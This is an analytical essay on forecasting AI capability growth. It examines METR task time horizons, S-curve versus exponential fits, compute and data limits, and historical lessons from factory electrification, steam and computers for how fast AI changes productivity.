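METR also tested AI systems on a few repairs to its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI systems performed as expected from the contractors' times. An hour on METR's scale therefore means an hour of work for a capable person who is new to the project. Someone who already knows the project might do the same work in a few minutes.

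In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the horizons badly overstate what AI does in practice. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons at 80% success, then compares them with horizons he derives from records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. For the best system at the start of September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his figure for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his figure for Google (about 9 minutes).

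Naam's figures for OpenAI come from the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. This suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours, roughly a fifteenth of the working week that METR's update implies. OpenAI's own figures therefore support a large gap, although it looks smaller at 50% success than at 80%.

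However, the two sets of hours may not measure the same thing. Fortune (2026), reporting earlier figures from OpenAI, wrote that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Those hours measure the agents' time. If the 46% figure does too, the tasks would be longer on METR's scale and the gap narrower, because agents usually work several times faster than people.

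For Google, Naam relies on documents about its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end, and that people remain involved even where AI has automated some parts. This conclusion fits Naam's account, but it is about the speed of research, so it can't confirm a horizon of 9 minutes.

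One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, since his long horizons come from a conversion and not from METR's tests. METR's update allows a rough check. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% ones, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies about 7 to 10 hours at 80%. That is much less than 26.7 hours, so the 133-fold gap looks inflated. But the lower estimate is still 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is consistent with Naam's smaller multiple.

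Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies Naam studied. He has little data from Anthropic, and most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is redacted. But a 33-fold lead would require five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress even at the latest rate.

The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. METR's tasks have a known solution, while a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks. If 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon, however capable it was. This is a good reason to prefer the comparison at 50%.

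Familiarity with the work could explain much of the remaining difference between the two horizons. If OpenAI counts the hours its own researchers would need, a task that takes them 12 minutes might take METR's contractors between one and 3.6 hours. OpenAI's internal horizon would then be much closer to METR's, but a company would also get less from the system than one might expect from a 40-hour horizon.

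None of these explanations accounts for Naam's report that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. At 3.6 months per doubling, it should have slightly more than doubled. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a slower trend, especially if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. But the growth rate matters, because a constant gap between tests and practice would leave the exponential intact, while a widening gap would mean that real work follows a different curve.

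OpenAI makes a similar distinction between what agents do and how fast research moves. In September, in an earlier report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expected the overall pace of research to increase more slowly than the use and output of agents, because research has many other bottlenecks.

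### Work that no program can check

METR's November update included two tests of judgment. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, the systems graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the systems graded the arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, who with Arvind Narayanan argues that AI is a normal technology, was not surprised that AI falls short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the new tests.

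One round of results can show that AI judgment is weak, but not how fast it is improving. There is reason to expect judgment to improve more slowly than coding. Developers have achieved much of the recent improvement in AI through reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well if a program can check an answer at once. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts may still disagree. For this reason, Epoch AI warns that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Success varies widely even within technical work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

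METR has found exponential growth in some other fields, from very different starting levels. It expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also found that AI systems scored substantially lower on software tasks when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests were used.

Reliability is another gap in the evidence. Many jobs need far better than 80% success, but measuring a 99% horizon would take many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. METR expects such a horizon to grow at a similar rate, though it would start much lower. With the $\beta$ calculated above for o3, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes.

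METR has measured exponential growth in the length of self-contained software tasks that AI models can complete and whose results a program can check. Nobody yet has a long enough series of measurements to calculate a doubling time for judgment, near-perfect reliability or work that depends on inside knowledge of an organisation.

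## Why it is hard to tell an exponential from an S-curve early on

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially so far, but an S-curve also grows that way at first. Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. The table shows its length in hours over five years with a ceiling of 100 hours, a ceiling of 10,000 hours and no ceiling.

| Time from start | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | No ceiling |
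|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 2 years | 39 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 years | 84 | 487 | 512 |
| 4 years | 98 | 2,900 | 4,100 |
| 5 years | 99.7 | 7,700 | 32,800 |

After one year the three curves are within 7% of each other, although one ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other. With the exact starting point and early growth rate, one could calculate the ceiling from a perfect measurement at that point. A horizon of 7 hours would imply a ceiling of 49 hours, 7.9 hours a ceiling of 553 hours, and 8 hours no ceiling. Nobody can measure horizons that precisely. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR says it does not fit a logistic curve to its data partly because, while growth shows no sign of slowing, small changes in the measurements lead to "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

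How far an S-curve has fallen below the exponential depends on how close it is to its ceiling $K$:

$$\frac{x_{\text{logistic}}}{x_{\text{exponential}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + x_{\text{exponential}}/K}$$

When the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 9% below it. The gap grows to a factor of two when the exponential reaches the ceiling, which is also when the S-curve reaches its inflection point. If a single measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, it can't show the bend before the inflection point.

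A series of measurements separates the two curves better than a single one because random errors partly cancel out. But analysts also have to estimate the growth rate, and a slightly slower exponential can fit the early bend of an S-curve. In the example, the curve with the 100-hour ceiling would seem to have doubled every 4.1 months over the first year and every 4.5 months over the first two years, when it is 39% of the way to its ceiling. The curve takes about 13 months to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half, and only a few leading AI models come out in that time.

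### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued for an S-curve. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the ceiling, steepness and midpoint that gave the smallest squared errors. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

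Ge and colleagues then built a second model around an explanation of why growth might slow. Developers first improved language models by making them bigger and training them on more data. From September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, they also trained reasoning models. The second model gives each kind of progress its own S-curve and multiplies the two:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

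Here $h$ is the time horizon and $d$ is the release date. The base curve $b$ and the reasoning curve $r$ are logistic curves that rise from 0 to 1, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ scale their contributions. For models without reasoning, $r$ is zero. The two curves multiply because reasoning is supposed to amplify whatever the base model can do. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve, the latter four months after the paper.

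Ge and colleagues also tried the two-part model with exponentials and with splines, which are flexible curves made of joined pieces. They used mean squared error to compare all of these with METR's exponential. The table adds the square root of each figure, which gives a typical error. These errors appear to be in minutes, judging by their size.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
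| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with logistic curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve fits much better, but the comparison favours it because Ge and colleagues chose that curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the latest models. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of 200 seconds instead of two would be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but by only 3.3 minutes. A curve that put GPT-5's horizon 10% too low would be wrong by 14 minutes, and squaring the errors makes this one count 17 times as much. The logistic fit is therefore barely affected by the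 years when horizons grew from seconds to minutes, which supply much of the evidence for an exponential.

Ge and colleagues also calculated the errors in-sample, on the same 15 models they had used to fit each curve. A curve with more parameters usually does better on such a test, whether or not it predicts anything. METR's exponential has two parameters, a logistic curve has three and the two-part model has at least six. Epoch AI used a stricter method when it looked for acceleration, comparing how well several curves predicted held-out data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of capability.

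Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They call their own comparison of errors unfair, describe continued exponential growth as plausible, and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than make a rigorous one. The title became bolder when the paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later that year. The new title begins with *Position* and states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

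### How the fit did on later models

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which for the single curve is 6 June 2025. METR's estimates at the time, listed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. If the curve's horizon on 6 June was between these two estimates, its ceiling was between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

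METR had already published a longer horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which it added to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. In early January, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, used the model's figure of 4 hours 50 minutes as an example. Ge and colleagues did not include Opus 4.5, but it would not have settled the matter, because its 95% interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes. Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper, was much stronger evidence. After correcting a statistical mistake in early March, METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed in May with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a lower bound of 8.5 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is more than ten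 times the curve's ceiling.

METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so the later horizons are not on exactly the same scale as the ones Ge and colleagues fitted. The change probably matters little here, because METR got the same doubling time as before, 196 days, when it combined its new estimates with old ones for the earliest models. Dividing the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 2.3, to allow for the systematic timing error that ErnestScribbler considered, still gives 5.2 hours.

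A reader of the early 2026 blog post *METR Time Horizons* also noted that Opus 4.6 looked like a leap at a 50% success rate, but at 80% it was roughly on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. This suggests that noise had inflated the 50% figure. However, a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart is still exponential growth.

The single curve therefore failed within weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives it first place in a "hall of fame" of S-curves that people saw too early. But the curve's failure doesn't show that growth has no ceiling, because a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would fit the horizons measured in 2026 about as well as an exponential does.

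The two-part model left more room for growth. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. In the model's formula, the reasoning curve was halfway up in June 2026, so completing it could at most double the horizon. The base curve was past its halfway point, so completing it would less than double the horizon again. The ceiling was therefore less than four times the model's value for June 2026. Extending the horizon of o3 or GPT-5 at METR's long-run rate gives six to seven hours for that summer, which implies a ceiling somewhere below 28 hours. GPT-6 Astra appears to be above that too, although its horizon estimate depends on METR's new and less certain tasks.

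It is too early to judge the model's main prediction, that growth would slow from the middle of 2026. Only five months have passed, and growth on an S-curve slows gradually after the inflection point. The evidence so far is against the prediction, since the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal cites is shorter than the long-run one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), reports that METR also found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. He adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence behind its assessment had several plausible interpretations.

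Several more years of growth might not refute the two-part model, because Ge and colleagues expect a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrives. If horizons keep doubling, a defender of the model can say that a breakthrough has started a third S-curve.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

A series of S-curves can produce long exponential growth, provided that new ones keep starting. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple case, in which $k$ logistic curves of equal steepness have evenly spaced inflection points and multiply together:

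$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

Here $x$ is time and $\alpha$ is the gap between one inflection point and the next. Long before its inflection point, each curve grows like $e^x$, so at the start the product grows like $e^{kx}$. Between the first and last inflection points it is roughly

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\Big)^2\right)$$

which keeps rising, but by a smaller and smaller percentage. After the last inflection point the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

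Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential progress that lasts until the final inflection point, though with a shrinking growth rate. If three curves each double every year at first, their product doubles every four months. Once one of them has levelled off, the product doubles every six months, and once two have, it takes a year. Anyone tracking the doubling time would therefore see the slowdown well before the final inflection point. In METR's series, by contrast, the doubling time has fallen from seven months to under four.

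The theorem can't produce an acceleration because all its curves are growing from the start. Real technologies arrive at different times, as reasoning did in 2024, and a new one can raise the growth rate. The long-run trend therefore depends on how often breakthroughs arrive. Ge and colleagues suggest reading METR's extrapolation as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming.

In lighting, each new kind of lamp started its own S-curve, with long waits in between. The airspeed record followed the same pattern and then stopped. Astral Codex Ten describes three or four generations of engine, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets, each of which improved until it neared its limits and a better design replaced it. The last one topped out at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, a record that the American SR-71 spy plane set in 1976 and still holds. Faster flight was already known to be possible.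 The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had reached about 7,270 kilometres an hour in 1967. The trend ended because hardly anyone wanted to pay for faster aircraft. An engineer who understood ramjets could have predicted the limit of that design, but would also have had to predict budgets to know that no successor would follow.

### How well trend forecasts have done

People also forecast plateaus that don't arrive. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of solar power, using a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra. The International Energy Agency repeatedly projected in its annual World Energy Outlook that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. The agency bases its main scenarios on governments' existing policies and does not call them forecasts, but many readers treated them as forecasts. United Nations demographers made a similar mistake when they kept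 expecting declines in countries' birth rates to slow.

More systematic tests have found that simple extrapolation works fairly well. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies. They applied each formula to the early part of a technology's history and checked its predictions against later costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially.

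Three years later Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift, and tested this on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, the variance of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, based on $m$ years of data, is

$$s^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of one year's surprises. The first term comes from surprises that have yet to happen and the second from error in the estimated trend. With seven years of data, roughly what METR has, the typical error seven years ahead is 2.3 times the error two years ahead. A short extrapolation of METR's trend therefore deserves far more trust than a long one.

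These results apply only partly to AI. Both studies were about costs, while METR measures the length of tasks. Technologies with decades of cost data are also mostly the ones that succeeded, so the sample probably contains too few trends that ended early.

For a trend whose causes nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. A process that has lasted $T$ years has a $T/(T+s)$ chance of lasting another $s$ years. If we date the growth of AI from 2019, the trend is seven years old and has a 22% chance of changing within two years.

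The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the present trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it was 20 months old when the post appeared in May 2026, and the chance of a change within two years rises to about 55%. The change could also be an acceleration, like the one in 2024. Lindy's law is useful against someone who is sure that AI will level off this year, but it is little help in predicting the next decade.

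### What could impose a ceiling

A forecaster who knows what drives a trend can do better than any of these rules. Developers have improved AI largely by using more computing power, which requires chips, electricity, data and money. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that the computing power behind leading models grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as their time horizons.

The most obvious limit is money. A budget of $100 billion a year that tripled annually would pass $1 trillion after about two years and the world economy's annual output after a little more than six. Chips do more computing per dollar each year, so spending can grow more slowly than computing power, but this only delays the limit. According to the post's forecast, further growth at this pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

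Besides costing money, chips and electricity limit how fast AI computing can grow, because chip factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor supplies. If its computing tripled every year and chips became no more efficient, within six years it would need more power than the United States uses on average. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would still be possible by 2030, and that electricity and chip production would be the tightest constraints.

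Data might run short sooner. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable public text written by people, and expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human text in mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers, so a shortage might mainly slow improvements in models' judgment.

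A developer's total computing power also limits the growth of reinforcement learning. While reinforcement learning uses 1% of that power, the developer can increase it nearly a hundredfold by taking capacity from other work, but once it uses half, the developer can only double it this way. After that, it can grow no faster than the total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, returning to roughly one doubling every seven months. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, with no sign yet of the predicted slowdown.

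Limits on inputs would probably not produce the flat top of a logistic curve. If time horizons grow as fast as computing power and computing power grows 3.5-fold a year, horizons double about every seven months. If shortages cut that growth to 1.4-fold a year, horizons would double about every two years, which is much slower but still exponential. Better methods could make up some of the difference, as they seem to have done since 2024, when horizons began to grow much faster than computing power.

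How far capability gets before the limits take effect also matters. A time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would have to double between five and six times to reach 2,000 hours, or one working year. That would take until about the middle of 2028 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or until early 2030 if each took seven months. At either rate, a shortage of money or power that began after 2030 would come too late to prevent a horizon of one working year, at least on the self-contained software tasks that METR measures.

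## Why electricity took forty years to change factories

According to premise 3, firms will be slow to reorganise around AI however fast its capability grows. The best-known evidence comes from American factories, which began to drive machines with electricity in 1883 but had no surge in productivity until the 1920s.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine usually drove everything. It turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. More belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and that turning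 them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room, and fires spread through the belt holes.

The first electric factories replaced only the engine. In 1895 a motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, stood near the engine it had replaced and drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Wires let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

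During the 1890s some factory owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short line shaft. They could then stop one group while the others ran, and they typically used 20% to 25% less coal. But energy was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so saving a quarter of it cut total costs by less than 1%.

The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. It usually cost more to install than group drive. Each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest load, so the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the whole group. But once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and overhead cranes could move heavy pieces. Roofs and walls no longer had to support the shafting. David and Wright (1999), in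 *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe the single-storey factories that resulted, where materials moved faster and more reliably between machines.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told a meeting of engineers that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. His figures came from manufacturers' own reports, which probably over-represent successes. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

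### The surge of the 1920s

The economic historian Paul David made this history famous among economists with his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to a summary on the history website HNN, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have seen little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how long this remained true. The two right-hand columns give the change over the preceding ten years.

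| Year | Electric share of power driving machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

Total factor productivity is output relative to all the inputs that statisticians count, often labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, this measure grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which David and Wright take as a sign of a common cause.

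David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, links the surge to electricity passing half of factory power. He points out that, algebraically, a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it reaches the halfway mark. The table fits this explanation only loosely. Electricity's share rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 in the 1920s, yet output per hour grew six times as much in the 1920s.

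The way factories used their motors could explain the difference, because the electric share counts a motor that turns an old line shaft the same as one that drives a single machine (unit drive). Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which system factories used, so Devine dated the spread of unit drive from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools. He concluded that it became the most common system only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. The ratio of factories' power capacity to their capital supports his conclusion. It had barely changed since 1889 but rose by more than a third in the 1920s, as expected if owners were switching to unit drive, which needed much larger total motor capacity.

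### The causes of the delay

For a long time, electricity was too expensive. In 1891 steam was still cheaper for factories that used a lot of power. David reports that the price of electricity, adjusted for inflation, fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902. It fell by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. At those rates, power in 1920 cost less than a fifth of what it had cost in 1892, and nearly all of the fall came after 1902.

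Cheap power depended on large power stations and a grid to carry their electricity. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories still ran on electricity they generated themselves. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity from utilities. Steam turbines had made large stations much cheaper to build per unit of power, but the obstacles were partly political. David and Wright note that utilities could build regional networks more easily once they had largely escaped regulation by town governments.

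Existing factories were another obstacle. Suppose running costs are $100 per product in an old plant and would be $80 in a new one. Replacing the old plant pays only if the new building and machines cost less than $20 per product, because the owner has already paid for the old ones. David and Wright attribute much of the slow adoption before the 1920s to this calculation. High investment in the 1920s then produced many new factories, which owners could design around electricity. A few old factories lasted much longer. In 1962, a shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn its line shafts.

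Owners also had to learn how to design an electric factory, and toolmakers had to learn how to design machines for it. Production machines traditionally came with pulleys for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range for individual motors. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926. Suppliers could speed up the learning. From 1905 the utility Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

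The price of power and the state of the grid were problems with the technology and its supply, while the reluctance to scrap old plant came from the technology's users. Learning new designs involved both the technology and its users. These causes reinforced each other, because factories would not switch until power was cheap, and utilities could not make full use of large, efficient stations until they had more customers.

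The distinction matters for premise 3, that diffusion was slow because of users. Forty years is roughly the time from the first electric drive to the middle of the productivity surge. But David himself dates the main technical parts of a universal electricity supply to about 1902 or 1903. The surge began about sixteen years later, and electricity got cheaper every year in between. Factory owners who rejected electric drive in 1895 were often making a sensible decision, because the product was immature.

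Factories could switch to electricity quickly once the technology was mature, as Britain's did. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s electricity supplied about the same share of power in its factories as in American ones. David and Wright attribute this speed to Britain's ability to copy methods that Americans had learned by trial and error. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War but far below the American rate in the 1920s. They suggest that this was partly because American employers could hire many high-school graduates who adapted easily to new routines, while British apprenticeships were in decline and nothing had replaced them.

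### How much of the surge came from electricity

American factories went through other changes in the 1920s besides electrification. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year before 1914. Hourly wages in industry, adjusted for inflation, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to get more out of each worker. Ford's moving assembly line also spread to other industries in that decade. David and Wright include all of this in their account, but they treat the assembly line as part of electrification. One could also treat it as a separate invention that happened to work better with electric motors.

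The most direct challenge to David's account comes from Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015). In *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, they recalculated American productivity for 1899 to 1941 using better data on workers' education and on service industries. They estimate that electrical equipment, including its indirect benefits to the factories that used it, accounted for only 28% of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity during the 1920s. Its contribution also varied more between industries than that of all other sources combined. They conclude that productivity rose in so many industries because many separate improvements arrived together.

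Their method could understate electricity's role. They estimated its indirect benefits by comparing industries, as David had done, to see whether those that added more electric motors also gained more productivity. This comparison would miss any benefit that electricity brought to every industry equally, perhaps by making good factories easier to build. But David's case also depends on the link between motors and productivity across industries, so he can't easily dismiss a finding that it explains little of the surge.

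If Bakker and colleagues are right, the 1920s are weaker evidence that a long wait for a general-purpose technology ends in a large jump in productivity. The wait is just as long on their account, because factories bought motors when they did regardless of how much the motors raised productivity.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists have also asked whether some of the delay is an illusion in the statistics. Total factor productivity is what remains of growth after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour:

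$$g_A = g_Y - s_K\,g_K - s_N\,g_N$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, $s_K$ and $s_N$ are capital's and labour's shares of output, and $g_A$ is total factor productivity growth. The calculation gives the wrong result if firms produce or use something that statisticians don't count. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this happens whenever a general-purpose technology arrives, because firms have to make complementary investments in new processes, training and management. These investments create real assets, but most never appear in the accounts.

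Suppose 100 workers at a firm make 100 units of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to redesign the work and train their colleagues. In year 3 all 100 make goods again, and the new methods raise output to 110 units. The last two columns show productivity as an index that starts at 100.

| Year | Goods produced | Measured productivity | Productivity with the redesign counted |
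|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 106 |

In years 1 and 2 the firm also creates an asset worth 20 units, if we value the redesign at the goods the ten workers would otherwise have made. The statistics leave out this asset, so measured productivity falls by 10%. In year 3 measured productivity jumps by 22%, but part of the extra output is the return on the hidden asset. If a normal return, including wear and tear, is 20% a year, the asset supplies 4 of the 110 units. The firm then uses 104 units of input to make 110 units of output, so its true productivity has risen by about 6%. On a chart, measured productivity first dips below the true figure and then rises above it, in the shape of a J.

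Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the stock market to estimate hidden assets in the real economy. If investors value a firm at much more than its measured assets would cost to replace, some of the difference probably reflects assets that the accounts omit. When they add the hidden assets connected with computer hardware and software, American total factor productivity is 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3% a year, so official figures understated growth over that period, but not by enough to explain why it had slowed so much. The hidden assets connected with AI still had only a small effect.

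Share prices are a risky guide during a boom, when investors may be paying for hopes that never come true. The theory also makes early disappointment hard to interpret. If the ten workers in the example had spent two years on a redesign that failed, measured productivity would have dipped by the same amount, and only the lack of a later rise would have shown that the money was wasted.

The J-curve may plausibly also help explain why electricity took so long to change factories, but nobody seems to have measured factories' hidden assets before 1919. Part of the long decline in output per unit of capital had a simpler cause. Owners who added motors but kept their shafts and belts were paying for two systems at once.

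### Steam and the computer

The other standard examples of delay are steam and computers. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the gains came only after 1830, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whom Kishtainy cites. The industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to affect the total, and moving workers into factories took time. But steam required much less reorganisation inside the factories than electricity did. Devine points out that owners who switched from a water wheel to a steam engine could keep their shafts and belts. Steam is therefore good evidence that general-purpose technologies take a long time to affect a whole economy, but weaker evidence that redesigning workplaces causes the delay.

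The computer resembles electricity more closely. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that it was too early to expect much. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. In the late 1980s, then, they had spread about as far as electric power had in factories around 1900. Many offices also used personal computers as terminals for their existing mainframes, much as factories had attached motors to their old shafts.

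Jack Triplett, an economist who specialised in measuring prices, objected that the dynamo's timetable was irrelevant because computers were getting cheaper much faster than electricity had. David answered with an estimate that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, which is close to the rate for electricity after 1902. Triplett thought this estimate greatly understated the fall. David replied that bulkier software was using up much of the extra speed. He wrote that the comparison gave a reason for patience in 1990 but could not be used to predict whether or when a surge would come.

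Productivity did eventually surge in the computer age. Figures quoted by Bakker and colleagues imply that output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, and that producing and using information technology contributed about 1.5 points of this. The surge began roughly 25 years after the first microprocessor went on sale in 1971. The wait for electricity was 36 years, from the first electric drive in a factory to the start of the surge in 1919, and the wait for steam was about 60 years. The waits have become shorter, but there are only three of them, and the length of each depends on which invention is chosen as the start. The computer surge was also brief. Syverson (2022) showed in a talk that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries.

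## How fast AI is spreading, compared with earlier technologies

In under four years generative AI, the kind that writes text, code and images, has reached a larger share of Americans than electric light reached in forty. If it also changes workplaces that much faster, premise 3 is wrong about AI. But a technology can have many users who work much as they did before, so three measures of adoption need separating:

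- Reach is the share of people or firms that have tried a technology or use it at all.
- Intensity is how much they use it, for example as a share of their working hours.
- Reorganisation is how far they have changed jobs, procedures and equipment to suit it.

In 1895, the Taftville mill ran all 1,200 of its looms on electricity but had reorganised almost nothing. Many scientists are now in a similar position with AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week. Yet the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for about 41% and shrunk for about 25%.

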